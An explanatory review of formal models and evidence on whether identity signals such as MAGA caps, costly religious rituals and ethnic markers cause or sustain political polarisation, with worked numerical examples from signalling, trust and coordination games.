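# Identity signalling and political polarisation: the models and the evidence

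## What an identity signal is and what it might do to polarisation

Political polarisation is the division of a society into opposed camps that differ in their views, dislike each other, or both. Identity signalling is the display of group membership through clothes, slogans, stated opinions, donations or coded remarks. Economists, biologists and political scientists have built formal models of when observers believe such displays, and some have also asked whether the displays help to keep political camps apart. There is little doubt that people signal their group membership, but it is much harder to establish whether polarisation would be weaker if they stopped.

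The red cap bearing "Make America Great Again" (MAGA), Donald Trump's campaign slogan, is a convenient example of an identity signal because nearly every American knows what it signals. In April 2025 Rhodes, Eichen and colleagues, in *What MAGA means to Americans*, asked 1,000 people to write down what the slogan meant to them. Republicans wrote about jobs, military strength, border enforcement and "traditional" values. Democrats wrote about white supremacy, a mythical past and a personality cult. The contrast may be a little too neat, because the researchers had ChatGPT pick out three themes for each party. They also asked about the slogan, not about a person wearing it. Still, it seems fair to guess that a Republican who passes someone wearing the cap sees a probable ally and a Democrat sees something nearer to a threat, though both have learnt the same fact about the wearer.

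### Signals and cues

An identity signal shows others that the sender belongs, or does not belong, to some group. According to the review *Models of Identity Signaling*, these signals affect cooperation, conflict and whom people learn from. A person's own group is their ingroup, and everyone outside it is their outgroup. Trump supporters, for example, are part of a Democrat's outgroup.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes signals from cues by whether they benefit the sender. A deer's limp is a cue because it helps the wolf but not the deer. In politics, a cue is a trait, such as an accent or a make of car, from which others infer group membership even though nobody displays it for that purpose. The same object can be both a signal and a cue. Corey Looby, a database manager quoted in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does This Red Cap Make Me Look MAGA?*, used to travel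 in a red cap of the university's Badgers teams. The cap was a signal about the university, but strangers glared, and Looby thought they had read its colour as a cue to Trump support. Looby left the cap at home after that.

How much an observer learns from a signal also depends on who lives nearby. Smaldino (2019), in *The Evolution of the Social Self*, points out that being Jewish is so common in New York that announcing it reveals little about a person's outlook, while in suburban Colorado it may be worth signalling to find others. Similarly, a Republican badge might make an observer nearly certain that the wearer votes Republican, but the observer would already have been 90 per cent confident where nine residents in ten do, and only 10 per cent confident where one in ten does.

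### A signalling game with numbers

Economists analyse such displays as a game between a sender and a receiver. The sender has a type (loyal or not, able or not) that the receiver cannot see. The sender chooses a signal, and the receiver infers a type from it and responds in a way that matters to the sender. An equilibrium is a stable outcome in which no sender gains by switching signals and receivers never observe anything that contradicts their beliefs.

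*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard worked example, in which the sender is a job applicant and the signal is education. Suppose half the applicants produce 1 unit of output and the other half produce 2. The employer cannot tell them apart before hiring, so the wage equals the output the employer expects. Schooling adds nothing to output in this model, but it is harder for low-output applicants. *y* units of schooling cost a low-output applicant *y* and a high-output applicant *y*/2.

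Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling produces 2, and that anyone with less produces 1. Nobody then has a reason to pick any level except 0 or 1.5, and the applicants face these net payoffs:

| Applicant | No schooling | 1.5 units of schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Low output | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| High output | 1 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 |

Low-output applicants stay away, high-output applicants enrol, and the employer's belief turns out to be right. This is a separating equilibrium, in which different types send different signals, so the signal reveals the type. With a threshold of *y*\*, low-output applicants abstain if 1 > 2 − *y*\* and high-output applicants enrol if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, so every threshold between 1 and 2 separates them. A threshold of 1.9 sorts people no better than one of 1.1 and wastes more effort. Signalling can even leave both types worse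 off. Without it, the employer would pay each applicant the average, 1.5, which is more than either type nets in the table.

Separation can collapse in several ways into pooling, where different types send the same signal and it reveals nothing. One way is for the employer's belief to change while the costs and types stay the same. If the threshold is still 1.5 but the employer regards unschooled applicants as an average mix and pays them 1.5, a high-output applicant who enrolled would net only 1.25. Nobody enrols, so the employer never sees a schooled applicant who could prove the belief wrong.

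Pooling can also happen at a positive level of effort. If the employer assumes that any applicant with less than 0.4 units is a low producer, and pays everyone else the average, even low producers do better to enrol (1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, against 1). Everyone then has the qualification, so it no longer helps the employer tell high producers from low ones. A lapel pin works the same way if every candidate wears one because a bare lapel would look bad.

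The separating case depends on schooling costing one type more than the other. If it cost both the same, any wage that tempted one type to get schooling would also tempt the other. Spence counted time and psychic costs as well as money, so the model can also apply to politics. A local party branch, for example, could replace the employer, and afternoons at a street stall could replace schooling. A committed supporter minds the afternoons less than a lukewarm one, so the branch can learn something about supporters' commitment from who turns up.

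A difference in benefit can also separate supporters from opportunists. If the stall costs everyone 1.5, but acceptance by the branch is worth 2 to a real supporter and 1 to an opportunist, the supporter nets 0.5 by turning up and the opportunist loses 0.5. A costly signal is therefore one that observers believe because sending it costs outsiders more, or benefits them less, than it does members. A high cost alone is not enough. The cost also depends on the setting, since wearing the same cap costs almost nothing at a Trump rally but may cost a lot in an office full of Democrats. Observers can learn much about the wearer's commitment only in the office.

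Most political displays are cheap signals, which take little or no money or effort to send, but many are still honest. A cheap signal is informative only if senders have no reason to mislead. For example, two strangers at a conference might each enjoy dinner with someone from their own party and find it dull with anyone else. A Democrat who claimed to be a Republican would only get a dull evening, so each stranger can believe what the other says about their party. The encyclopedia's example is a student who wears a favourite band's T-shirt, hoping to meet people with similar tastes. Spence (2001), in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets*, wrote that signals are not terribly complicated when the parties share the same incentives.

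Now suppose half the people who claim to be Democrats are Republican campaign workers looking for gossip. If listeners believe them, the workers gain and the listeners lose, so the workers say exactly what real Democrats say. After hearing the claim, a listener still thinks there is a 50% chance that the speaker is a Democrat. To keep the workers out, the branch needs a signal that is harder to fake than a spoken claim.

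Bystanders also affect what people signal. Two Democrats with every reason to be frank with each other may still keep quiet if a hostile boss can hear them. An overt signal is one that both the ingroup and the outgroup can read, while a covert signal is one that the ingroup reads more reliably than the outgroup does. *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks* (van der Does, Galesic and colleagues, 2022) describes both kinds in political talk online.

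### Three meanings of polarisation

Issue polarisation, often called ideological polarisation, is the distance between groups' positions on policy. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other political side. Partisan sorting is the alignment of party with other traits, such as religion, region or taste. A claim that signalling "polarises" could mean any of these, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

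Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate a party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Levine's *affective polarization is symmetrical* charted the ratings that Americans gave the other party in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. These fell from almost 50 in the late 1970s to the mid-twenties by 2016. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reports that they fell again in the 2024 survey. But a survey answer is itself a display that requires no sacrifice. The political scientist Fiorina calls it "cheap talk", a chance to cheer for one's team, so some of the measured dislike may be signalling rather than a result of it.

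Dislike and disagreement do not always occur together. Falkenberg, Cinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards global equity in political polarization research*, cite the Netherlands as a country with marked ideological polarisation but without great hostility between parties, and Montenegro and Serbia as countries with severe hostility although the main parties are largely moderate. Bankert and Zingher (2026) observe in *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?* that scholars increasingly accept that strong partisanship does not inevitably produce hostility to the other party. Someone who fervently displays a party badge may therefore bear no ill will towards the party's opponents.

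Falkenberg and colleagues also found that, of 1,309 papers on political polarisation that mention a country, 650 mention the United States. The United States may be a poor guide to the rest of the world. Among 12 rich democracies, affective polarisation rose most there over 40 years, but its level is middling among 53 countries.

Sorting can happen without anyone changing their opinions. In a group of 100 voters split evenly between two parties, say 50 go to church. If each party has 25 churchgoers, an observer who meets someone at church learns nothing about how that person votes. If people then switch parties until one has 45 churchgoers and the other has 5, an observer who guesses that a churchgoer votes for the first party will be right nine times in ten, though nobody's faith or policy views have changed. Sorting turns ordinary traits into cues, so people can more often infer each other's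 politics without anyone meaning to signal. *Social Sorting and Affective Polarization*, from the University of Vienna, summarises work by Liliana Mason and Luca Versteegen that links this alignment of identities to greater prejudice and conflict between groups.

### Causing, sustaining or revealing

Signals cause polarisation if the division would not have arisen, or would have stayed smaller, without them. They sustain it if the division, whatever started it, would shrink once people stopped displaying their side or others could no longer recognise it. They only reveal it if they rise and fall with the division but removing them would not change it. A yearly increase in the number of party signs on a street is equally consistent with all three.

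Cultural transmission is a serious rival to signalling as an explanation for why polarisation lasts. *Economic Models of Identity Formation and Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2026) surveys models in which parents try to pass on their own trait, and children they fail to persuade copy a random adult. Parents in a minority try harder, because the random adult will probably belong to the other group, and this extra effort stops either group from dying out. If both groups of parents care equally about passing on their trait and find it equally hard, the population settles at half and half. If one group cares three times as much, it settles at three quarters of the population. Nobody in this basic version signals their identity, yet the two groups last for generations. The model doesn't explain why they might grow to dislike each other more.

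### The chain from display to division

Signals sustain polarisation only if four things happen, and each can happen without the next. People adjust their displays to their audience, receivers read those displays, receivers treat the sender differently because of what they read, and this treatment affects attitudes, social ties or beliefs in ways that renew the division.

To show that people adjust their signals to their audience, a study has to find that similar people signal differently before different audiences. A higher number of Democratic signs in Democratic districts is not enough, since more Democrats live there. Assigning audiences at random is a more reliable method. In a behavioural experiment by van der Does and colleagues, participants adjusted their signals to the politics of their audience.

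Studies can test whether observers read a signal by measuring whether they guess the sender's group better than they would from each group's share of the local population alone, and whether ingroup and outgroup observers guess equally well. The guesses need to be checked against the sender's actual group because observers can be confident but wrong, as the glaring strangers Looby describes were about the cap, if Looby understood them correctly.

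Treatment means behaviour, preferably with something at stake, such as sharing money, offering a job or withholding an invitation. Deseret News (2025) reported that a fan was removed from a soccer match over a MAGA hat, and recalled that the National Football League had fined the player Nick Bosa for wearing one on the field. Neither case shows how the same officials would have treated someone wearing a Democratic hat, or a hat with any other message. An experiment can vary the display while holding everything else fixed. It should also test why people respond as they do, because distrusting an opponent out of an expectation that they will cheat is different from refusing to cooperate out of dislike.

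Feedback is the hardest step to test, since it takes time and the effect becomes part of the cause. Looby's cap is an example. Say a town has 100 red caps, 40 of them MAGA caps and 60 from universities and baseball teams. A red cap seen from across the road then means a Trump supporter 40 per cent of the time. If half of the other wearers get tired of being glared at and leave their caps at home, the figure rises to 40 in 70, or 57 per cent. The people glaring are now right more often, and more of the remaining 30 wearers give up their caps. This is Spence's self-confirming belief. It makes the signal more accurate, but it does not by itself make people dislike each other more. To test whether displays polarise people, researchers have to measure feelings, friendships or opinions before and after exposure to them, and again some time later. *Affective polarization around issues* (2025) proposes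 that hostility between opinion camps depends partly on how far people act on and express their opinions, which is a reason to study displays but not yet a finding.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tests the effects of party labels and opinions separately. In ordinary life the two usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one a listener is reacting to. In the experiment, 1,983 American adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot, and the researchers randomly varied the chatbot's stated party and whether it agreed with the participant. Before the conversation, participants rated their own party an average of 47.5 points warmer than the other party. Compared with participants who talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party, those who talked to an agreeing one from the other party ended with a warmth gap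 5.3 points smaller, and those who talked to a disagreeing one from their own party ended with a gap 3.1 points smaller. Participants' own positions on the issue did not shift.

At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered again, and nearly all the differences had gone. However, people who had met a disagreeing chatbot from their own party still saw that party as further from their own view. Every participant had a conversation, so the comparison cannot show whether one group warmed or another cooled. A single chat of up to four exchanges is also a weak substitute for years of seeing caps and signs and hearing remarks. If displays do sustain dislike, it is probably because people encounter new ones before the effect of the last has worn off. Testing this would require varying people's exposure for months.

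## Costly and free signals that win trust inside a group

An afternoon at a party's street stall tests a supporter's commitment and may also win a few votes, but many groups demand things that produce nothing. Hare Krishnas shave their heads, and the Book of Leviticus tells worshippers to burn healthy animals. *Sacrifice and Stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) gives an economic explanation of why groups with such rules can thrive, even if every member is rational and nobody enjoys the sacrifice for its own sake.

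### Why a group might demand waste

Iannaccone treats a congregation as a club that each member enjoys more when the others take part more. Hymns sound better in a full church, and sick members depend on neighbours who turn up to help. This tempts people to free-ride, enjoying the others' effort while adding little. A congregation can't easily measure effort, and it can hardly turn people away while trying to convert them, but it can see, for example, whether someone has shaved their head.

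An invented example shows how a useless rule can help a congregation. Suppose membership is worth 12 to each person if every member works for the congregation, and 6 if only half do. Working takes 1 off a person's payoff, and anyone can get 4 by spending their time elsewhere. Half the people interested are zealous and will work, while the other half are lukewarm and won't. Without an entry rule everyone joins, because the lukewarm net 6 and the zealous net 5. Now the congregation requires a shaved head. This takes 2 off a zealous person's payoff but 9 off a lukewarm person's, because the lukewarm have more friends and business outside. The lukewarm would net only 12 − 9 = 3 by joining, so they stay away. The zealous now net 12 − 1 − 2 = 9 instead of 5, even though the shaving itself produces nothing. Requiring members to publicly profess an absurd belief could also keep the lukewarm out.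 If members compete to show their zeal, they may each give up well over 2.

The shaved-head rule also changes how existing members spend their time. Suppose a member values an evening in a bar at 5 and an evening at the temple at 4. If drinkers' stares reduce the value of the bar to 3, the member goes to the temple, and the others there benefit from the company. An entrance fee might also keep out less committed people, but it wouldn't make the bar less attractive. Econlib's *Religious Fundamentalism and the Art of Motorcycle Club Maintenance* finds the same two effects among bikers and among professors at leading universities, who tend to look down on colleagues' outside consulting. For polarisation, making outside activities less attractive is the more worrying effect. A group can have good reason to make its members unwelcome elsewhere even if they bear outsiders no ill will, and its members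 then meet fewer people who disagree with them.

*Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013) tested the theory in a laboratory game with no doctrine or group identity, to exclude the possibility that people join strict groups simply because they like strictness. Each player had ten tokens. A token kept was worth 1 experimental dollar to its owner, while a token given to the group paid 0.40 to each of its four members, or 1.60 in all. A selfish player keeps everything. If all four do so, they end with 10 dollars each, compared with 16 each if they all give everything.

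In another version, players first chose how much of the value of kept tokens to destroy, from 5 to 45 per cent. The researchers put players with similar choices in groups of four and applied each group's average choice to all its members. In the strictest possible group, a kept token is worth 0.55, so giving it away costs the giver 0.15 instead of 0.60. A purely selfish player still gives nothing, but someone who values the satisfaction of giving a token at 0.30 now gives. Aimone and colleagues found that the stricter groups kept out free riders, attracted people who cooperate when others do, and received larger contributions. Their members could expect to gain on average but ran a greater risk of loss. If nobody in the strictest group gave anything, each member would end with 5.5. The experiment supports the theory's account of free riding, but the game had no opposing group, so it can't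 show how members of strict groups treat outsiders.

### Communes, prayer and sincere belief

Communes are a good place to look for the same effect outside the laboratory, because they collapse if too few members work. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected the rules of 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Sosis and Alcorta's *Signaling, Solidarity, and the Sacred* lists the 22 kinds of requirement the study counted, from giving up coffee or jewellery to celibacy and surrendering all belongings. The 30 religious communes averaged seven requirements and the 53 secular ones averaged three. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but among secular communes the number of requirements made no detectable difference.

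The secular result doesn't fit Iannaccone's theory well, since a ban on coffee should put off a lazy socialist as much as a lazy Shaker. Believers expect a reward after death, so a fast may seem less of a sacrifice to them than to a sceptic who only wants the free meals. In a secular commune, committed members and free riders may find the rules equally hard to bear. Sosis and Alcorta also draw on the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, who argued that religious rituals create more lasting trust because they rest on claims that nobody can disprove. The secular communes may also have had too few rules for an effect to show.

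Even the religious result could have other explanations. A commune that survives for decades has time to add rules, and one that starts with devoted members can impose more of them without losing anyone. The count of rules also gives a ban on coffee the same weight as a requirement of celibacy. Political parties, like secular communes, don't promise an afterlife, so the secular communes may be the better guide to politics.

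An experiment on Israeli kibbutzim, which Sosis and Alcorta also describe, measured cooperation directly. Two anonymous members of the same kibbutz each decided how much to take from an envelope of 100 shekels. If their requests added up to more than 100, both got nothing. Otherwise each kept what they asked for, and the remainder grew by half before the two split it equally. Two people who each took 20 ended with 65 each, compared with 50 each if they had both taken 50. Members of religious kibbutzim took less than members of secular ones, and the difference was largely due to men who attended synagogue daily. Religious men who didn't go daily took about as much as religious women, who have no duty of communal prayer.

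Daily prayer therefore seems to be an honest signal, in that the men who perform it cooperate more. Since the players were anonymous, nobody could respond to a partner's record of attendance, so the experiment doesn't show that prayer wins trust. It also doesn't show that prayer makes men cooperative, because cooperative men may pray more. LEVYNA's *Costly signals induce more trustworthiness when used in religious settings like pilgrimages* provides some separate evidence about observers. It reports an experiment by Radim Chvaja, Martin Lang and colleagues in which costly religious signals conveyed trustworthiness better than secular ones.

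In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a rival explanation of costly acts. Children and newcomers get most of their beliefs from other people, who may not believe what they say. Henrich argued that learners therefore look for credibility-enhancing displays, acts that a person would be unlikely to perform without sincerely holding the belief. A villager who calls a well clean and then drinks from it is more convincing than one who only praises the water, even though drinking does the villager no harm if the water is clean. Similarly, a preacher who gives up wealth and marriage may convince onlookers that the preacher's god is worth the sacrifice.

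In Iannaccone's theory, a required sacrifice sorts people whose zeal already differs, whereas in Henrich's, seeing the sacrifice can make an onlooker more zealous. The same fast might keep a lukewarm adult out of a congregation and make a member's child devout. The commune records can't separate the two explanations, because they don't show whether strict communes attracted more devoted people or made their recruits more devoted. Henrich's theory has its own difficulty with the secular communes, since a socialist who hands over all their property should make socialism more credible to the young. If Henrich is right, such displays could help keep political camps apart by passing conviction from one generation to the next. Researchers could test this by following the beliefs of people who had seen such sacrifices and of similar people who had only heard the doctrine.

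### A trust game with a hostile outgroup

*Signals of belonging* (Macanovic, Tsvetkova and colleagues, 2024) adds the threat of an enemy, which is absent from Iannaccone's model of free riders and Henrich's model of learners. In its example, hunters approach a camp after so long away that nobody there can tell whether they belong to the band or have come to raid it. The people in the camp are the trusters, who decide whether to let the hunters in. The hunters are the trustees, who can first show a sign of membership, such as a tattoo or a local dialect, at a cost of *c*. If the camp trusts them, they either honour that trust or abuse it.

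| Outcome | Truster gets | Trustee gets, before any signalling cost |
|---|---|---|
| The truster refuses | 20 | 20 |
| An ingroup trustee honours trust | 40 | 40 |
| An outgroup trustee honours trust | 30 | 30 |
| An outgroup trustee abuses trust | 5 | 35 |

A trustee gets 40 for honouring the trust of a member of their own group and 35 for abusing it, so they prefer to honour it. With an outsider, honouring trust gets them only 30, so they always abuse it and take 35. Two strangers from different groups would each get 30 if trust were given and honoured, which is better than the 20 each gets when the truster refuses, but the truster has no reason to expect the trustee to honour it.

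Macanovic and colleagues also assume that outsiders can neither fake nor recognise a group's signal, and that trusters reveal their own group when they place trust. Trustees therefore know the truster's group, while trusters have to guess the trustee's.

Here, outsiders can't imitate the signal at any cost, so observers would believe it even if members could send it free. The cost only makes members less willing to send the signal, whereas in Spence's model it keeps impostors out.

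Without signals, a truster can go only by the rate *α* at which they meet members of their own group. Someone who trusts everybody gets 40*α* + 5(1 − *α*) on average, and someone who trusts nobody gets 20. Trusting everybody is the better choice only if *α* is above 15/35, or about 43 per cent. If members meet their own group 20 per cent of the time, trusting everybody would bring 12, so trusters refuse everyone. If they meet it 80 per cent of the time, trusting everybody brings 33, so trusters trust everyone and accept occasional betrayal.

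Macanovic and colleagues prove two theorems about stable outcomes. One shows that a signalling equilibrium, in which all the group's trustees signal and its trusters trust only people who signal, exists if and only if *c* ≤ *α*(40 − 20) = 20*α*. A trustee pays the cost in every encounter but gains the extra 20 only when the truster belongs to the same group. Signalling can therefore cost at most 4 when *α* is 20 per cent, and 16 when it is 80 per cent.

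By the other theorem, every group also has an equilibrium without signals, in which trusters trust nobody if the group is a minority and everybody if it is a majority. A minority can therefore stay in this equilibrium even when signalling would benefit all its members.

### How signalling gets started

To escape distrust, a group needs some trustees who signal and some trusters who pay attention to the signal. Trusters in a minority were already refusing everyone, so they risk nothing by making an exception for people who show the right sign, however few there are.

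Majority trusters who start to insist on a signal gain 15 whenever they meet an outsider, because they get 20 instead of 5, but lose 20 whenever they turn away a member of their own group who hasn't signalled. If *β* is the share of the group's trustees who signal, insisting is worthwhile only if 15(1 − *α*) ≥ 20*α*(1 − *β*). For a group that meets its own members 80 per cent of the time (*α* = 0.8), the left side is 3 and the right side is 16(1 − *β*), so at least 81 per cent of its trustees must already be signalling.

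Trustees in either group gain from signalling only if the share of attentive trusters is above *c*/(20*α*). The table gives the thresholds when the signal's cost, *c*, is 3.

| | Minority, *α* = 20% | Majority, *α* = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Trusters' policy without signals | Refuse everybody | Trust everybody |
| Trustees who must signal before trusters pay attention | None | 81% |
| Trusters who must pay attention before trustees signal | 75% | 19% |

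Majority trusters ignore the signal until most trustees send it, and no trustee wants to send a costly signal that trusters ignore. This works against the advantage that the bottom row seems to give the majority, whose trustees meet their own trusters more often and so recover the cost more easily.

Macanovic and colleagues then simulated 500 agents over 20,000 rounds to see whether random changes in behaviour could get signalling started. At first nobody signalled, and about half of each group trusted everybody while the rest trusted nobody. Agents met strangers and had no memory of past partners. They tended to copy members of their own group who had earned more, and occasionally changed their behaviour at random. The researchers ran each combination of settings 20 times.

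When signalling cost 1 and random changes were fairly common (a probability of 1 in 1,000 per round), almost all the minorities adopted it fully. At a cost of 3, groups with 20 to 40 per cent of the population generally did so. A group with 10 per cent couldn't, because the highest cost it can sustain is 2. The paper states that groups with 20 per cent or less cannot sustain a cost above 1. This contradicts both its theorem, which sets the limit at 4 for a group with 20 per cent, and its own results at a cost of 3.

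The outcome also depended on chance. When random changes were ten times rarer, a group of 30 per cent adopted the signal of cost 3 in only five of 20 runs.

Majorities rarely adopted costly signals. Free signals spread more widely because a trustee who starts sending one has no reason to stop, so signalling can become common by drift until trusters find it worth their attention. The share of trustees who must signal before that happens rises with the size of the majority, from half in a majority of 60 per cent to about two thirds in one of 70 per cent. In the simulations, majorities of roughly this size adopted free signals, but more slowly than most minorities did.

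Signalling depends on assortment as well as group size. Assortment means meeting or choosing similar people more often than chance would produce, and in the simulation it had opposite effects on small and large minorities. At one level of assortment, a group with 10 per cent of the population has 25 per cent of its encounters with its own members. The maximum signal cost it can bear rises from 2 to 5, so signalling becomes easier to sustain. A group with 40 per cent of the population needs only a little assortment to raise its share of in-group encounters to 49 per cent. Above a threshold of 43 per cent, its members can do well by trusting everybody, so they have less use for signals. A minority on a contested border therefore has more need of signals to tell friends from enemies than one that lives entirely apart.

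The members of a group can share unevenly in its overall gain from costly signals. In a minority of 20 per cent, a signal that costs 3 raises the average truster's payoff by 4 and the average trustee's by only 1. Trusters also received most of the gain from costly signals in the simulations.

Free signals can harm a minority. If the other 80 per cent start with no signals and trust everybody, minority trustees can cheat them, and a minority member averages 26 over the two roles. If both groups adopt free signals, minority members cooperate with one another but can no longer cheat the majority, and their average falls to 24. By the same calculation, a minority of 40 per cent would gain, from 24.5 to 28, because it has more of its own members to cooperate with and fewer outsiders to cheat.

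### Signals that outsiders can recognise or fake

Political signals are rarely as secret as this model assumes, so Macanovic and colleagues relaxed their assumptions one at a time. If outsiders can recognise the signal, they can refuse to trust anyone who shows it. In a minority of 20 per cent, a trustee who signals gains an average of 4 from ingroup trusters, but also loses an average of 12 if the majority would otherwise have trusted everybody. There is no such loss if majority trusters already insist on their own group's signal, and signalling by both groups can be stable. In the simulations, signalling still emerged when outsiders could recognise it, but only in a narrower range of minority sizes and at lower signal costs. Small minorities therefore have the strongest reason to keep their signals hard for outsiders to read.

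Faking was stable only when a small minority faced a large majority that already relied on signals. If the minority is 20 per cent of the population, a minority trustee gets an average benefit, before costs, of 4 from an honest signal and 12 from faking the majority's signal. Majority trusters who accept the fakes still average 33, which is more than they would get by refusing everyone, so the majority can keep relying on its signal despite some faking.

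Macanovic and colleagues also let trustees misidentify a truster's group. Most groups could tolerate many such errors, but the smallest minorities were the most sensitive to them.

### The conflict comes first

Whether signalling reduces trust between groups depends on how much trust there was before. Members of a majority that takes up signalling used to trust everyone and now refuse to trust outsiders. In a minority, signalling causes no such loss because members previously trusted nobody. The majority's refusals are a sensible precaution against betrayal and don't imply dislike, so they are not in themselves affective polarisation.

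Trustees in the model betray outsiders because Macanovic and colleagues deliberately set the reward for abusing an outsider's trust above the reward for honouring it. They also fix the two groups in advance. If the reward for honouring an outsider's trust were 36 instead of 30, trustees would honour everyone's trust, trusters would do well to trust everybody, and nobody would need a signal. The model can therefore explain how signals serve people who already have reason to fear each other, but not where that fear came from.

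Macanovic and colleagues suggest that signals which emerge in wartime might hamper cooperation once peace returns, but they leave this for later work. If peace raised the payoff from trusting an outsider to 36, a truster who still insisted on the old signal would get 20 from each outsider instead of a possible 36. Anyone who trusted an outsider by chance would earn more, and others in the group would copy them, so the habit should fade under the model's learning rules. The distrust would outlast the conflict only if people kept avoiding outsiders and never found out that those outsiders had become trustworthy.

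## Markers that coordinate one group and repel the other

In the trust game, outsiders betray anyone who trusts them because they gain by it. Many everyday dealings offer no such temptation. Two people who want to greet each other, settle a price or run a meeting mainly need to expect the same procedure, so even an easily produced signal of which customs they follow can be honest. Anthropologists call such a signal a marker when it is a visible and often arbitrary trait, such as a hairstyle or a way of speaking. An arbitrary trait has no meaning at first, so a theory of markers has to explain how it acquires one.

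### How a marker acquires its meaning

In *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers* (2003), McElreath, Boyd and Richerson set out to explain why ethnic groups stay distinct although people and ideas keep moving between them. They reject the popular idea that markers let people reserve their generosity for their own group. A selfish person who wore the marker would receive help without giving any, and others would copy this profitable behaviour until the marker no longer identified generous people.

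In their own model, each person follows one of two norms, say haggling or paying the stated price. When two people deal with each other, each gets 1 + *δ* if they share a norm and 1 if they don't, where *δ* is the benefit of a smooth dealing. Nobody can see a stranger's norm in advance, but everyone wears a marker, say a red or a blue scarf, and people tend to deal with others who wear their own colour. They also copy whoever does well, usually taking the norm and the scarf together, and a few move between groups each period.

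This movement first connects the scarf to the norm. Suppose 90 per cent of the people in one valley haggle and 90 per cent wear red, while in the next valley only 10 per cent haggle and 10 per cent wear red. Within each valley, a person in blue is as likely to haggle as a person in red, so scarf colour does not help predict who haggles. If the two populations mix completely, half of all the people haggle and half wear red. But most of the people in red came from the valley where most people haggle, so 82 per cent of them haggle, compared with 18 per cent of the people in blue.

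Once scarf colour is even slightly correlated with the norm, hagglers in red meet more fellow hagglers than hagglers in blue do. They earn more, others copy them, and the correlation grows stronger. Groups can diverge in this way even if the same marker is initially more common in both. In one simulation, that marker started at 80 per cent in one group and 70 per cent in the other, and the groups still ended up with different markers.

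The process fails if people move so much that one norm takes over everywhere. It also fails if they often learn the norm from one person and the scarf from another, or if they can't choose partners by scarf. In the last two cases, the groups can keep different norms without a marker to distinguish them. McElreath and colleagues never found the reverse, a lasting difference in markers between groups that behaved alike.

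A marker can nevertheless preserve a difference that would otherwise disappear. Followers of a rare norm usually do badly, because most people they meet do things differently. When people in the simulations chose partners by marker without error and always copied marker and norm together, this disadvantage vanished, and both norms survived even after migration had mixed the two groups evenly. The signals sustain the division in the sense that the rarer norm would die out if nobody could recognise its followers, although nobody in the model dislikes anyone.

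The model also predicts that markers should be most informative along the boundaries between cultures. In a ring of ten groups, the link between marker and norm was strong there and almost absent deep inside each culture. McElreath and colleagues mention archaeological work around Lake Baringo in Kenya that seems to fit this prediction, but they consider the data inadequate to test it.

### A population of 70 and 30

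People in the 2003 model use markers to decide whom to deal with. In *The evolution of identity signals for co-ordination in diverse societies* (Gabriel, Bell and Smaldino, 2026), people meet at random and use markers to decide how to behave towards each other. In the paper's example, Catholics prefer to greet people with a handshake and Protestants with a hug, but both would rather use the other group's greeting than have one person hug while the other holds out a hand.

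Suppose 70 per cent of a population prefer handshakes and 30 per cent prefer hugs. When two people use the same greeting, each scores 2 if they prefer it and 1 if they don't. If their greetings don't match, both score 0. If there are no signals and everyone sticks to their own preference, a hugger matches only with other huggers and averages 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. A hugger who switches to handshakes matches with the majority and averages 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. So huggers switch, and switching becomes more attractive as others do it, until everyone shakes hands. Huggers then score only 1 even when they meet each other.

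If the huggers now wear a pin, hug anyone with a pin and shake hands with everyone else, they earn an average of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3. The handshakers still earn 2.

| Outcome | Majority member earns | Minority member earns |
|---|---|---|
| No signals, each group keeps to its own greeting | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| No signals, everyone shakes hands | 2 | 1 |
| Signals, with handshakes in mixed meetings | 2 | 1.3 |
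| Signals, with hugs in mixed meetings | 1.7 | 2 |

The two outcomes with signals produce the same total, so they can't be distinguished by efficiency alone. The simulations gave 1,000 agents random habits and let them copy the more successful members of their own kind. In these simulations, mixed meetings were more likely to follow the larger group's custom. Gabriel and colleagues note that the outcomes they call optimal need not be fair.

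Without signals, stronger preferences can make everybody worse off. If people valued their preferred greeting at 2.5 instead of 2, a hugger would average 0.75 by continuing to hug and 0.7 by switching. Both groups would then keep their own greeting and fail to coordinate whenever they met, even though the huggers would earn 1 if they all switched together. Many of the simulations without signals ended this way, but none of those with signals did. In a few populations that could signal, the signals never became meaningful, but everyone used the same greeting.

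This case best supports the view that markers ease dealings between groups. The pin helps the minority keep its custom without coming into conflict with the majority, and mixed meetings go as smoothly as they did when everyone conformed.

Handshakers, however, have no reason to look for pins, since they shake hands with everyone, and Gabriel and colleagues found that large groups tended to ignore signals. If wearing a pin lowers the wearer's payoff by *c* per meeting, only the huggers, who are the minority, bear that loss. The first hugger to wear one gains nothing, because nobody else has a pin. If a share *s* of the huggers already wear pins, another hugger gains 0.3*s* by joining them, so if *c* is 0.1, a pin is worth wearing only once a third of the huggers have one.

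Coordination can also fail because a majority ignores signals. Gabriel and colleagues added a third group that gets nothing from any greeting except its own. In one common outcome, the smallest group learned to greet each person the way that person preferred. The larger of the two flexible groups ignored signals and always used its own greeting, so it failed to coordinate whenever it met the inflexible group, even though its members would have gained something by using that group's greeting.

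People can also display more than one identity at once, and this sometimes helps rivals coordinate. In another version of the model, two groups get nothing from each other's greeting, but both accept a third greeting from a wider culture they share. In about half of the simulations, each group came to wear both its own marker and a shared one. Members of the two groups could then recognise the shared marker when they met and use the common greeting. Two Americans from opposite parties who both wear a veterans' badge might coordinate in a similar way.

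Preferences in this model never change, so huggers who shake hands for years don't grow to like or resent it. The model supports the claim that signals help people with different customs get along, but it can't rule out that constant reminders of group membership slowly make the groups dislike each other.

### Avoiding what the other side uses

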